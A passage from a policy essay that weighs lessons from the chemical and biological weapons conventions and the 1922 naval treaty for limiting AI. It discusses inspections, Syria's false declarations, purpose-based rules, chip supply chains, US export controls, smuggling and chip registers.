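Routine inspections cover only sites that a government has declared, which would not include a secret weapons plant. The convention therefore lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, including a military base. The accused government may not refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

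The inspected government may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team lands. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, it must begin recording the vehicles that leave the site, and within 108 hours it must let the team inside the perimeter. The inspection can last up to 84 hours. The government may use managed access here too, so inspectors might find much of the equipment in a missile factory under covers.

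The delays and covers that the convention allows during inspections came out of a long argument. In 1984, when few people expected the Soviet Union to agree, the United States proposed very intrusive inspections of government sites at short notice. The Soviet Union accepted the principle of mandatory challenge inspections in 1987, and American officials then had to consider what Soviet inspectors might see at bases that had nothing to do with chemicals. Britain ran practice inspections at its own military sites and concluded that managed access could protect most secrets. By 1991 the United States was asking for weaker rules than it had proposed in 1984.

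This history fits Vaynman and Volpe's theory rather well, which classes chemical weapons as indistinguishable but niche. Inspections of ordinary chemical plants mostly threatened commercial secrets, which companies and governments found ways to protect. Negotiators had much more trouble with inspections that could expose unrelated military secrets.

No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection, the convention's strongest tool for finding a hidden weapons plant. A request would be a public accusation, and it would embarrass the accuser if inspectors found nothing, perhaps because the host had used the 108 hours to hide evidence. Governments with suspicions have preferred to raise them privately or to ask for clarification through the Executive Council.

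## Whether a purpose-based rule would work for AI

Under the chemical weapons treaty, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose. A similar rule for AI would let governments ban only harmful purposes, without restricting chips or models. The chemical rule has been in force since 1997, and the biological weapons treaty has much the same rule but no inspectors, so there is some evidence of how such rules work in practice.

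### The record of the chemical ban

Eight members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, most of it Russian or American, and by July 2023 they had destroyed all of it under OPCW supervision. The general-purpose criterion contributed little to this impressive result, because an artillery shell full of sarin could be recognized as a weapon without a subtle test of purpose. Heydenrych points out in *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons* that the result covers only the stocks that members declared.

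*Controlling Chemical Weapons in the New International Order* (Caves and Carus, 2022) reports no known use of chemical weapons by a member in the convention's first 15 years, a record Syria later ended. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, and the next month Syria joined the convention to avert American air strikes. It declared 27 production facilities and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the OPCW verified that all of them were destroyed.

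The declaration was false. From 2014 inspectors reported 26 gaps and contradictions in it, and by May 2026 they had resolved only seven, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Meanwhile the Syrian air force kept using chemical weapons. SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, reports that OPCW investigators attributed three attacks in March 2017 to the air force, two with sarin and one with chlorine that hit a hospital.

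In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons, including any chlorine not intended for permitted purposes such as water treatment. The order applied the general-purpose criterion as its drafters intended, but Syria did not comply. In April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights.

Inspectors made real progress only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. By July 2025 the OPCW had "no doubt" that his government had continuously tried to mislead it, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 109th Session* (2025). In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, including some rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The OPCW suspects more than 100 sites besides the 26 that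 Syria had declared.

The Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights on 9 July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reported. The full total may never be known. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff (2026), in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, that he did not expect a completely accurate declaration. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders have vanished from a site near Aleppo.

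For a decade, inspectors knew that Syria was hiding something but could not find it, yet no member is known to have demanded a challenge inspection there. Members have instead used milder procedures. In June 2025 Benin, Chad and Mauritania asked Sudan, through the Executive Council, to clarify allegations that it had used chemical weapons. Ukraine has invited OPCW experts three times to examine evidence from its front line, and on each visit they confirmed the presence of CS, a tear gas banned in war.

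Attackers have also used nerve agents that were not listed in the convention's schedules. In March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. The schedules did not include Novichoks, so laboratories had no duty to declare them, although using one as a weapon was illegal. The members took 20 months to amend the schedules, adding several groups of Novichoks and related agents in November 2019. It was the first change to the schedules since the treaty took effect. Nine months later, in August 2020, Alexei Navalny survived a poisoning with a similar agent, and OPCW laboratories found that it was not in the amended schedules either.

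The criterion also has to apply to companies and individuals, whom the convention binds only through national law. As of July 2024, 147 of the 193 members had fully adopted its definition of a chemical weapon and 137 its definition of permitted purposes, according to the OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2024). Another 29 had no relevant legislation. Most of those, such as Chad, Haiti and Barbados, have little chemical industry, so the gap may not matter much. A similar gap would matter more for AI, because private companies own most of the leading models and a customer can use one from any country with an internet connection.

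### The same criterion without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a very similar rule. It bans germs and toxins of "types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or peaceful purposes. A vaccine maker may therefore grow anthrax bacteria, but not tonnes of them.

The biological treaty has no equivalent of the OPCW. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares five international security agreements to draw lessons for AI, describes the treaty's support unit as having three full-time staff. Since 1987 members have been supposed to report annually on their laboratories and vaccine plants, but nobody has the authority to check the reports. The drafters could accept the lack of verification partly because the United States had already given up its biological weapons, which the Nixon administration considered of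 little military use.

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official guardians. From 1973 it ran a secret programme, Biopreparat, that employed more than 50,000 people and produced anthrax and smallpox in enormous quantities, some of it intended for intercontinental missiles. Western governments learned the programme's scale only when two of its scientists defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

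A strong sign of the Soviet biological weapons programme came in April 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and no international body could inspect the site. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. An inspectorate could have asked to see the hospital records, even if it might not have found the weapons laboratories.

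Members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add inspections in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, for two reasons according to Wasil and colleagues. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that a country could still hide a large weapons effort in facilities it did not have to declare. The United States also worried that inspections could expose companies' proprietary information. Tougher inspections would have addressed the first objection but made the second worse, which is the trade-off Vaynman and Volpe describe.

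Wasil and colleagues conclude from these cases that verification is essential, and that the lack of it undermined the biological treaty. I think the evidence supports a weaker conclusion. Syria also cheated on a large scale, even though it was a far weaker state than the Soviet Union and its treaty had the most thorough inspections of any global ban on a weapon. For ten years, the OPCW publicly documented that Syria's account was incomplete. This record justified sanctions and gave inspectors a list of questions to take to the new government, but it did not stop the attacks.

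They also say that the OPCW's power to carry out challenge inspections has been crucial to its effectiveness. That is hard to show, because no member has requested one. The threat of an inspection may have deterred some cheats, but it did not deter Assad.

### A criterion for AI

A rule for AI that followed the chemical treaty closely might have four clauses:

1. An AI weapon is any trained model, or any group of chips that trains or runs one, unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose.
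2. The type and quantity of the models or chips must fit that purpose.
3. Equipment specially designed to put a model to a prohibited use is an AI weapon even if it contains no model.
4. Permitted purposes are peaceful work, protection against AI weapons, law enforcement, and military activities that do not depend on a specified property of AI.

The last clause is the hardest to complete. In the chemical treaty the property is toxicity, which distinguishes a chemical weapon from all of an army's other uses of chemicals.

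AI has no property that a purpose-based rule could name to separate forbidden uses from permitted ones. A model needs much the same ability to interpret images and text to choose targets as it does to plan deliveries or translate manuals. To have any effect, the rule would have to name a property, but if it named "intelligence" or "decision-making", it would forbid nearly all military AI, which the leading powers would never accept.

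Drafters could instead list the prohibited purposes and permit everything else. The table gives four candidates, each with the lawful activity closest to it.

| Prohibited purpose | Nearest lawful activity | How other states might learn of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Launching nuclear weapons without a human decision | Using AI for early warning or to advise commanders | Probably only from spies or defectors |
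| Designing chemical or biological weapons | Research on drugs, vaccines and protective equipment | By finding the weapons, or by a model developer's report |
| Attacking hospitals, power or water supplies through computer networks | Searching one's own networks for flaws | From the damage, though finding the attacker may take months |
| Letting an armed drone choose human targets by itself | A drone whose operator approves each strike | From witnesses or captured equipment, with difficulty |

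A list like this is clear enough for a treaty, and the second purpose is already illegal under the chemical and biological conventions, with or without AI. The chemical rule automatically covers new poisons, but this list would automatically cover only new models, not new kinds of harm. The treaty's members would have to add those, and the Novichok amendment shows how slow that can be.

A purpose-based rule is also harder to apply to AI than to chemicals because many users share one model. A tank of phosgene has one owner at a time, and each tonne goes into one product. A company's model can serve a school, a bank and an army in the same minute, and the company may not know what the army is doing with it. If the developer has published the model weights, it will not know who the users are. The treaty would have to classify each user's purpose rather than the model's, and there are hundreds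 of millions of users.

### Type and quantity

The test of type is easy to apply to sarin, because the molecule itself is strong evidence of purpose.

Some AI systems are also obviously for war, such as a small model trained only to pick out tanks in thermal images and run on a chip that fits inside a missile. But the systems that cause most concern are general models, whose design doesn't show whether they are for military or civilian use. An inspector with full access might establish that such a model could help plan an attack, but the same would be true of a copy used by a bank. Developers can reduce a model's particular dangerous skills, but the absence of those skills from one copy proves little about another.

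Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast AI with the missiles covered by a 1987 treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25. The two missiles looked alike from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads, without opening the missiles. Fujimoto and Benz find no comparable test for a harmful AI system. Researchers are learning to interpret how models work internally, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

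That comparison makes AI look slightly harder to verify than it is. The neutron test showed only which of two known missile models was in the canister, not what the Soviet Union intended to do with it. A cryptographic fingerprint of the weights can already identify a known AI model in the same way. The hard part is deciding which AI models to forbid, and no instrument will settle that.

Quantity is of very little use in judging a model's purpose, because a model can be copied quickly and many times. It is more useful for chips, which can be counted, but it is hard to say how many would be too many for a civilian purpose. AI companies buy nearly all the computing power they can afford, and a company with ten times as many chips as its rival may just have ten times as many customers.

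The amounts needed for a prohibited use can also be very small. In a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips, a single server with eight of them is enough to run many large models. That is 0.008 percent of the total, a much smaller share than the 0.1 percent of a phosgene plant's output that inspectors would probably miss. A thief would also have to move 50 tonnes of phosgene out of the plant, whereas the server can be misused where it is and return to civilian work a second later.

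The third clause, on special equipment, looks more promising. The AI equivalent of an empty gas shell would be the equipment connecting a model to a weapon, such as a link that lets software fire a missile without anyone turning a key. This equipment has no civilian market, so banning it would cost the economy nothing, and it exists in relatively few places.

Some of those places are among the most secret in any country. No nuclear power is likely to let foreign inspectors trace the wiring of its launch system, because the inspection would also show an enemy how to disable it. The clause would be easier to check on exported weapons, which other governments can buy and take apart.

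### Who would inspect

An inspectorate for AI would need people who understand the newest models, and it would compete with the companies it inspects to hire them. Wasil and colleagues see this as a serious problem. They cite a 1946 American report on the control of atomic energy, which warned that a job consisting only of policing would attract the wrong recruits, and they suggest that an AI agency should also offer constructive work. The OPCW does some of this by training chemists and promoting the peaceful use of chemistry, which also gives poorer countries a reason to join.

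Inspectors would also need permission to look in the right place. In June 2025 an air attack hit a facility in Iran next to a site that Iran had declared to the OPCW. The facility itself was not declared, so the OPCW had no mandate to inspect or monitor it and had to write to the Iranian government for information. An AI agency would face this problem constantly, because a purpose-based rule applies wherever anyone runs a model. The agency could visit a company's largest data centres, but a forbidden use might be running on a few servers in an army base.

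The alternative is to investigate after an attack, which the OPCW does well. A chemical attack leaves evidence that the attacker cannot retrieve. In 2025, Ukrainian investigators collected grenades, soil and plants near the village of Mariivka. Two laboratories chosen by the OPCW independently found CS in the grenades, and there were traces in soil 15 metres away.

AI leaves much less evidence of how it was used. A drone's wreckage may contain a chip, but it will seldom show whether an operator approved the strike. The best evidence would be the attacker's own records, which the attacker can alter or delete. A treaty could require armies to keep tamper-proof logs and produce them on request, but a government that had broken the rule would have good reason to claim that the enemy had destroyed the logs.

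Even a clear finding of a violation does not ensure punishment. The OPCW can suspend a member's rights and refer a case to the United Nations Security Council, but it has no force of its own, and Wasil and colleagues attribute much of the long deadlock over Syria to Russian protection in the Council. The problem would be worse for AI because the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, each have a veto, so the Council would never punish either of them.

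Unreliable funding is another weakness. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz 2026) warned in October 2026 that the United States had halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, just as Syria was opening its sites. If a treaty that nearly every country has joined can lose support like this, a new agency for AI could not count on steady funding either.

### Limiting a use or limiting a capacity

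Suppose that all these problems had solutions. A purpose-based rule would still do a different job from the naval treaty.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a weapon that most armies could do without. Gas works badly against soldiers with masks and protective suits, and Assad used it largely against people who had neither. The convention doesn't limit the size of the chemical industry. A country could double its output of phosgene every year without breaking the treaty, as long as it all went into plastics.

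The naval treaty capped capacity, so a battleship counted towards its owner's total regardless of how the owner meant to use it. A power could not have kept an extra battleship by promising to use it only for ceremonies, and its rivals did not have to guess its intentions.

Several of the main reasons for wanting to limit AI concern capacity in this sense. One is the fear that a rival will gain a decisive lead in general ability, which it could later use for any purpose. Another is the fear that a developer will build a system that nobody can control. A rule based on intended purpose would address neither fear. A developer who sincerely intended to cure diseases could comply fully with the rule and still build an uncontrollable system.

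In December 1984 a methyl isocyanate leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Had the Chemical Weapons Convention existed then, the plant would not have violated it, because its purpose was peaceful and the type and quantity of its chemicals fitted that purpose. Safety rules have to cover such accidents. For this reason, MIRI's draft treaty would ban all training above a fixed amount of computation, whatever its purpose. That makes it much closer to the naval model.

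Some governments and campaigners want an agreement that rules out particular uses of AI rather than one that caps its overall power. For them, the ban on chemical weapons is a better model than the naval treaties. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not have to define AI, count chips or open laboratories to inspection. Neither side can check that the other is complying, so the statement depends on each side's own fear of an accidental launch. That is a fairly strong motive, probably stronger than any Bashar al-Assad had for giving up Syria's sarin.

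*Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Standfield, 2021) makes a comparable proposal for outer space, where almost any satellite could in theory ram another. It suggests banning deliberate damage to space objects, banning technologies with little or no civilian use, and monitoring those with both civilian and military uses. The ban on damage is the easiest part to apply to AI because it concerns what people do rather than what they own.

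Later writers are more doubtful than Wasil and colleagues that existing treaties offer a template. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that current arms control is unprepared for advanced models and that it may be too early for a formal AI treaty. They are more hopeful about confidence-building measures, in which governments exchange information about their military AI without accepting limits. They rely mainly on nuclear precedents and leave out the chemical treaty for simplicity, which is unfortunate because civilian industry matters far more to AI than it did to missiles.

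A treaty can combine these methods, as the chemical convention does with its purpose rule and its naval-style cap on Schedule 1 chemicals. A similar cap for AI would have to apply to something that inspectors can count and that few civilians would miss. Advanced chips are the easiest candidate to count.

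## Advanced chips and data centres

AI runs on physical chips, which in some ways resemble the battleships of 1922. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and the largest data centres are too big to hide. A naval-style limit on AI might therefore cap each country's total number of chips, much as the naval limits capped the total tonnage of warships.

### Where AI chips come from

An AI chip passes through many companies before it reaches a data centre. Four steps in this supply chain are especially hard to replace because few suppliers can carry them out.

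| Step | What happens | Main suppliers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | A machine uses light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer | ASML (Netherlands), the only seller of the most advanced machines |
| Fabrication | A factory turns the wafer into processors over several months | TSMC (Taiwan), which makes most of the leading AI chips |
| Memory | Other factories make stacks of very fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |
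| Packaging | A plant joins the processor and the memory into one unit | Mostly TSMC |

ASML's best chipmaking machines use extreme ultraviolet light and are about the size of a bus. The Dutch government has never let the company sell one to China. Chinese factories use older machines and expose each layer several times, which is slower and spoils more chips. According to research summarised in *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026), China is more vulnerable than the United States to a break in the chip supply chain.

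The naval powers built battleships in their own yards, so none of them could disarm another by refusing to sell. The chip supply chain gives a few governments that power, and it would also let a treaty start counting chips at a small number of factories. Hughes's abandoned ban on making warship parts in advance might be worth reviving for chips, because a company with processors and memory in stock can assemble them much faster than a yard could build a ship.

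### How much hardware there is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024 (Josh You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put growth in 2023 at roughly sixfold.

The total stock of computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If that growth continued, the stock would be nearly seven times as large by the end of a two-year negotiation to limit it.

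In September 2026 the largest AI data centre was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 946 megawatts of power for its computers. By November a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, had overtaken it with about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

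Sites like these are hard to conceal because they have enormous buildings, heavy power connections or gas turbines, and large outdoor cooling systems that satellites can photograph. In June 2026 Epoch AI estimated the capacity of Colossus 2 in several ways. A company filing supported a figure of at least 830 megawatts, the visible cooling equipment could handle about 850, and the power supply about 900. Outsiders could therefore measure the site's capacity to within about 10 percent without going inside.

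Outsiders know much less about the world as a whole. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, its satellite and permit research covered 86 sites in September 2026, which held an estimated 44 percent of all AI computing power. By contrast, each naval power in 1922 could list every battleship its rivals owned.

Electrical power is also a rough guide to computing power. Epoch AI puts New Carlisle at about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000, or 7 percent of the Colossus 2 total, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.16 million.

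| Site | Power for computers (megawatts) | H100-equivalents | Watts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 1,037 | About 700,000 | About 1,500 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 | About 1,160,000 | About 800 |
| Horinger | 170 | About 81,000 | About 2,100 |

A cap in megawatts would favour whoever had the most efficient chips. A cap on the number of chips would likewise favour whoever had the most powerful ones. In the third quarter of 2026 the American company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it makes with Google, which together had the computing power of 2 million H100s.

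The H100-equivalent is a better unit, but it measures only peak speed. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing power grew 2.6-fold, because newer chips do this work better than their peak speed suggests. The naval powers managed with tonnage, which was also a rough measure, but the fighting power of a ton of warship did not rise every year.

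Dividing a total between countries might be harder still. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If negotiators started from existing strength, as Hughes did, China would get about a seventh of the American total. Japan was allowed three-fifths of the American warship tonnage and still left the treaty over the ratio.

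Negotiators would also have to decide whether chips count against their owner or their user. The Colossus 2 data centre belongs to SpaceXAI, but Anthropic uses it, and Chinese companies rent computing power in South-East Asia. Warships were easier to assign because they flew the flag of the navy that commanded them.

### How chips differ from battleships

A hospital that analyses scans and an intelligence agency that analyses satellite photographs can use the same chip. Some military chips have special features, such as protection against radiation, but the chips in large data centres have no separate military version, so an inspector who examined one could not tell which kind of user it was meant for.

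Chips are also easy to move. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so a few people can load it into a van. A large data centre is as easy to spot as a battleship, but its owner can take it apart and ship the valuable parts elsewhere, whereas removing a battleship's guns and armour required a dockyard.

Converting a data centre takes very little time. Epoch AI defines an AI data centre as a place whose owners may use it to experiment on, train and deploy models. An operator switches a server from answering customers' questions to training a new model by stopping one program and starting another, with no structural work that a treaty could forbid. In early 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek described doing this daily, serving customers on all its machines at busy times and moving some to research and training at night. Converting the liner *Rawalpindi* took nearly two months.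 To keep such work slow, the 1922 treaty forbade most preparations in peacetime, apart from stiffening decks for guns of up to 6 inches.

A data centre built only to serve customers may lack the fast connections between thousands of chips that a large training run needs. A company that moved most of its machines to training would also have to turn customers away, and they would notice. But an operator with spare machines and a fast network could switch to training without any outward sign.

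Chips also differ from warships in that many weak ones can replace a few strong ones, whereas no number of armed liners could replace a battleship. Weaker AI chips can share a calculation, although they waste time passing data to one another and use more electricity. Horinger uses about two and a half times as much power as Colossus 2 for the same peak speed. A government with plenty of electricity might accept that, so it could get round a limit that covered only the best chips.

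A cap on a country's total computing power would avoid most of these difficulties. If every chip counted, inspectors would not need to know whether a bank or an army was using it, and owners could not evade the cap by switching a chip's use. The naval treaty treated battleships in the same way. However, such a cap would also restrict civilian computing. The naval equivalent would have been to limit all large passenger ships in order to control armed liners.

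Spending on AI data centres, hardware and networks reached 1.4 percent of American economic output in early 2026, twice its earlier share, according to Epoch AI. The New Carlisle site alone cost about $35 billion. A tight cap on chips would hurt the companies that expect to profit from this spending and the customers who depend on them.

### American export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The controls are the best available evidence of how a limit on dual-use hardware works in practice.

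American export controls on advanced chips apply to all of China because the American government could not find a way to single out the Chinese armed forces. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" is meant to give the military access to the best commercial AI. According to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, this is why controls aimed only at the military could not work.

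The first rules restricted chips based partly on how fast they could exchange data with other chips. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, manufacturers could avoid the restrictions by understating that speed or by selling chips whose speed the buyer could adjust later. The government also underestimated how much a developer could do with large numbers of weaker chips. It tightened the rules in 2023.

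The United States has since loosened some of its export controls on chips. In January 2026 it began to consider sales to China of the H200, a powerful but no longer leading Nvidia chip, case by case. Under the rule in the Federal Register, the exporter must show that the use is not military and list remote users from China and several other countries, and a testing laboratory must check every shipment. That check can confirm the type of chip but not how the buyer will use it. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028.

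A larger gap concerned chips that never went to China. For nearly twenty years, American officials had not counted renting out computing power as an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia over the internet. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) names one supplier, Singapore's Megaspeed, which sells Chinese customers computing time on chips in South-East Asia.

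German aircraft makers did something similar in the 1920s, when they built or registered their better machines in Sweden, Switzerland and Italy. The Chinese companies had an easier task because they only had to send data abroad.

In guidance of 31 May 2026, the government confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms needed licences for advanced chips wherever they operated (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*, 2026). A subsidiary could still rent computing power from another company. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, issued a rule to stop companies from evading the controls "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (BIS, 2026).

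The American interim final rule on remote access to GPUs took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance.

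The regulators calculate a chip's score in these units by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s, which have less than a thousandth of the computing power of Colossus 2. Those chips would draw about one megawatt, and an analyst could not distinguish their building from an ordinary office or warehouse in satellite images.

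The limit counted linked data centres together, so an operator could not avoid it by splitting one customer's work between two buildings. It also applied if a data centre's use changed later, for example if the owner of one built for local banks started renting it to a Chinese company. Operators that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence.

Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that anyone sending advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand now needs a licence, although buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

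That last exemption spares a harmless civilian use, but it brings back the problem of having to know what the chips are used for. A company could rent thousands of chips to recommend videos and then use them at night to train a language model. The government would have to rely on the operator to notice and report the switch.

Unlike the warship limits of 1922, these controls restrict only one side's access to chips. The United States accepts no ceiling on its own chips and has promised China nothing in return for compliance. It can change the terms alone, and did so in opposite directions in January and November 2026. China has no duty to stop smugglers and gains from every chip they deliver.

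Enforcement also depends on American diplomacy. On 16 November Donald Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. The chip controls are closer to the Allied limits on German aircraft than to the naval treaty, although the Allies at least had inspectors in Germany. Leaks in the chip controls show how easily people can move and rent chips, but not how a government would behave under a limit it had accepted because its rival was accepting one too.

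### Smuggling and Chinese substitutes

In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport found 72 servers with advanced AI chips, declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). The servers were worth 16.7 million Singapore dollars, or about 230,000 each. In October, Malaysia seized a second shipment, worth 12.2 million US dollars and labelled "electric components", according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

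*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), written for C4ADS, a Washington research organisation, uses trade and procurement records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Chinese universities and research institutes also bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million over about six months, in purchases hidden inside larger contracts. Most of these buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry.

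The true amount is almost certainly much larger. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, treats the gap as a possible sign of smuggling, but trade figures can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as when goods travel through a third country.

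At about $30,000 each, the average price in the university purchases, the missing $3.2 billion would buy roughly 100,000 chips. The leading data centres of mid-2024 had the computing power of about 100,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By late 2026, that would be less than a tenth of the computing power of Colossus 2. A hidden stock of chips can therefore matter a good deal when it is first assembled but much less two years later, if everyone else keeps building. It would keep its value for longer under a cap that stopped the others from building.

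China has also responded by making its own chips. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a study by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, could produce tens of millions of processors a year for Huawei if it gave them all its advanced capacity. That figure counts processors without the high-bandwidth memory they need, which Huawei cannot get enough of.

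According to Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its total output of computing power is about 200 times Huawei's. By 2028 the memory gap should shrink to 11 times, but the gap in computing power per gigabyte should grow to nine times, leaving Nvidia's output about 100 times Huawei's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply that year, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

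Chinese developers are nevertheless starting to use these chips. DeepSeek said that it had optimised its V4 model, released in preview in April 2026, for Huawei hardware, and Reuters reported that some of the training was done on Huawei chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* points out that Huawei did not say which stage of training used its chips. The stage matters because adjusting a finished model takes much less computing power than building one.

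The controls have probably slowed China down, but they could make a mutual limit harder to reach later because they give Beijing a strong reason to build a supply chain that no foreign government can observe or interrupt. A treaty that counted chips at TSMC's factories would cover nearly all of the world's AI computing power today, but it would cover less if China replaced its foreign suppliers.

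### Registers and location checks

American senators have proposed that the Commerce Department track exported AI chips to make sure nobody diverts them. Daley suggests a treaty version in which a body run jointly by the United States and China would compare records of how operators had used their chips with inventories of the chips.

A chip register could work much like the lists of ships in the naval treaty. The factory would record each chip's serial number, and every later owner would report a sale, a move or a breakdown. Owners would also have to hand over broken chips, because otherwise they could report working chips as broken and keep them.

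Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a data centre had declared 100,000 chips and 1 percent were missing, an inspector who looked for about 300 randomly chosen serial numbers would have a 95 percent chance of discovering that at least one was gone. To detect a loss of 0.1 percent with the same confidence, the inspector would need to check about 3,000, which is tedious but feasible. Inspectors could account for chips much better than anyone can for phosgene, because each chip is a separate object that a factory can number.

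This method cannot find unregistered chips, including those that smugglers delivered before the register began and any that a government made in secret. A treaty would need a count of the existing stock at the start, and each side would have to take some of the other's figures on trust. A chip factory would be difficult to hide because of its size, its machines and its need for specialised supplies, but a warehouse containing a few thousand old chips would be easier to hide.

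Location checks address the separate problem of chips being moved from their declared sites. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so each millisecond between message and reply allows for a distance of at most 100 kilometres. If a chip answers a computer in Kuala Lumpur within five milliseconds, it is no more than 500 kilometres away. A chip in Hong Kong, about 2,500 kilometres away, would need at least 25 milliseconds to reply, and delaying the reply would only make it seem farther away.

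The check fails if somebody extracts the secret key and puts it in a decoy that stays in Malaysia. The owner could also disconnect the chip and blame a fault. The rules would then have to treat a long gap in reports as a violation, or the chip would have to stop working until it reported. The second option would let whoever controlled the system switch off another country's computers.

China has already objected to the idea. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, contained a means of tracking it or shutting it down. Nvidia denied this. Beijing's suspicion was reasonable, since some American politicians wanted tracking to enforce controls against China. A mutual system would need hardware that both sides could examine, and American chips in American data centres would have to answer the same messages.

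Even with a perfect register, each government would know only how many chips the other had and where they were. That would be enough to enforce a cap on total computing power but not a narrower limit, because a chip in its declared building in Malaysia might be used to recommend videos, serve a customer in Shenzhen or train a forbidden model.

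## Large training runs

A register of chips does not record how the chips are used, so many proposals would instead cap the size of training runs. Of all the parts of AI, the largest runs most resemble warships under construction. They take months, need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, and cost more than all but a few developers can afford. Their size can also be expressed as a single number, which negotiators could write into a treaty. A lower cap would cover smaller runs too, and these resemble warships less.

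### Counting the operations

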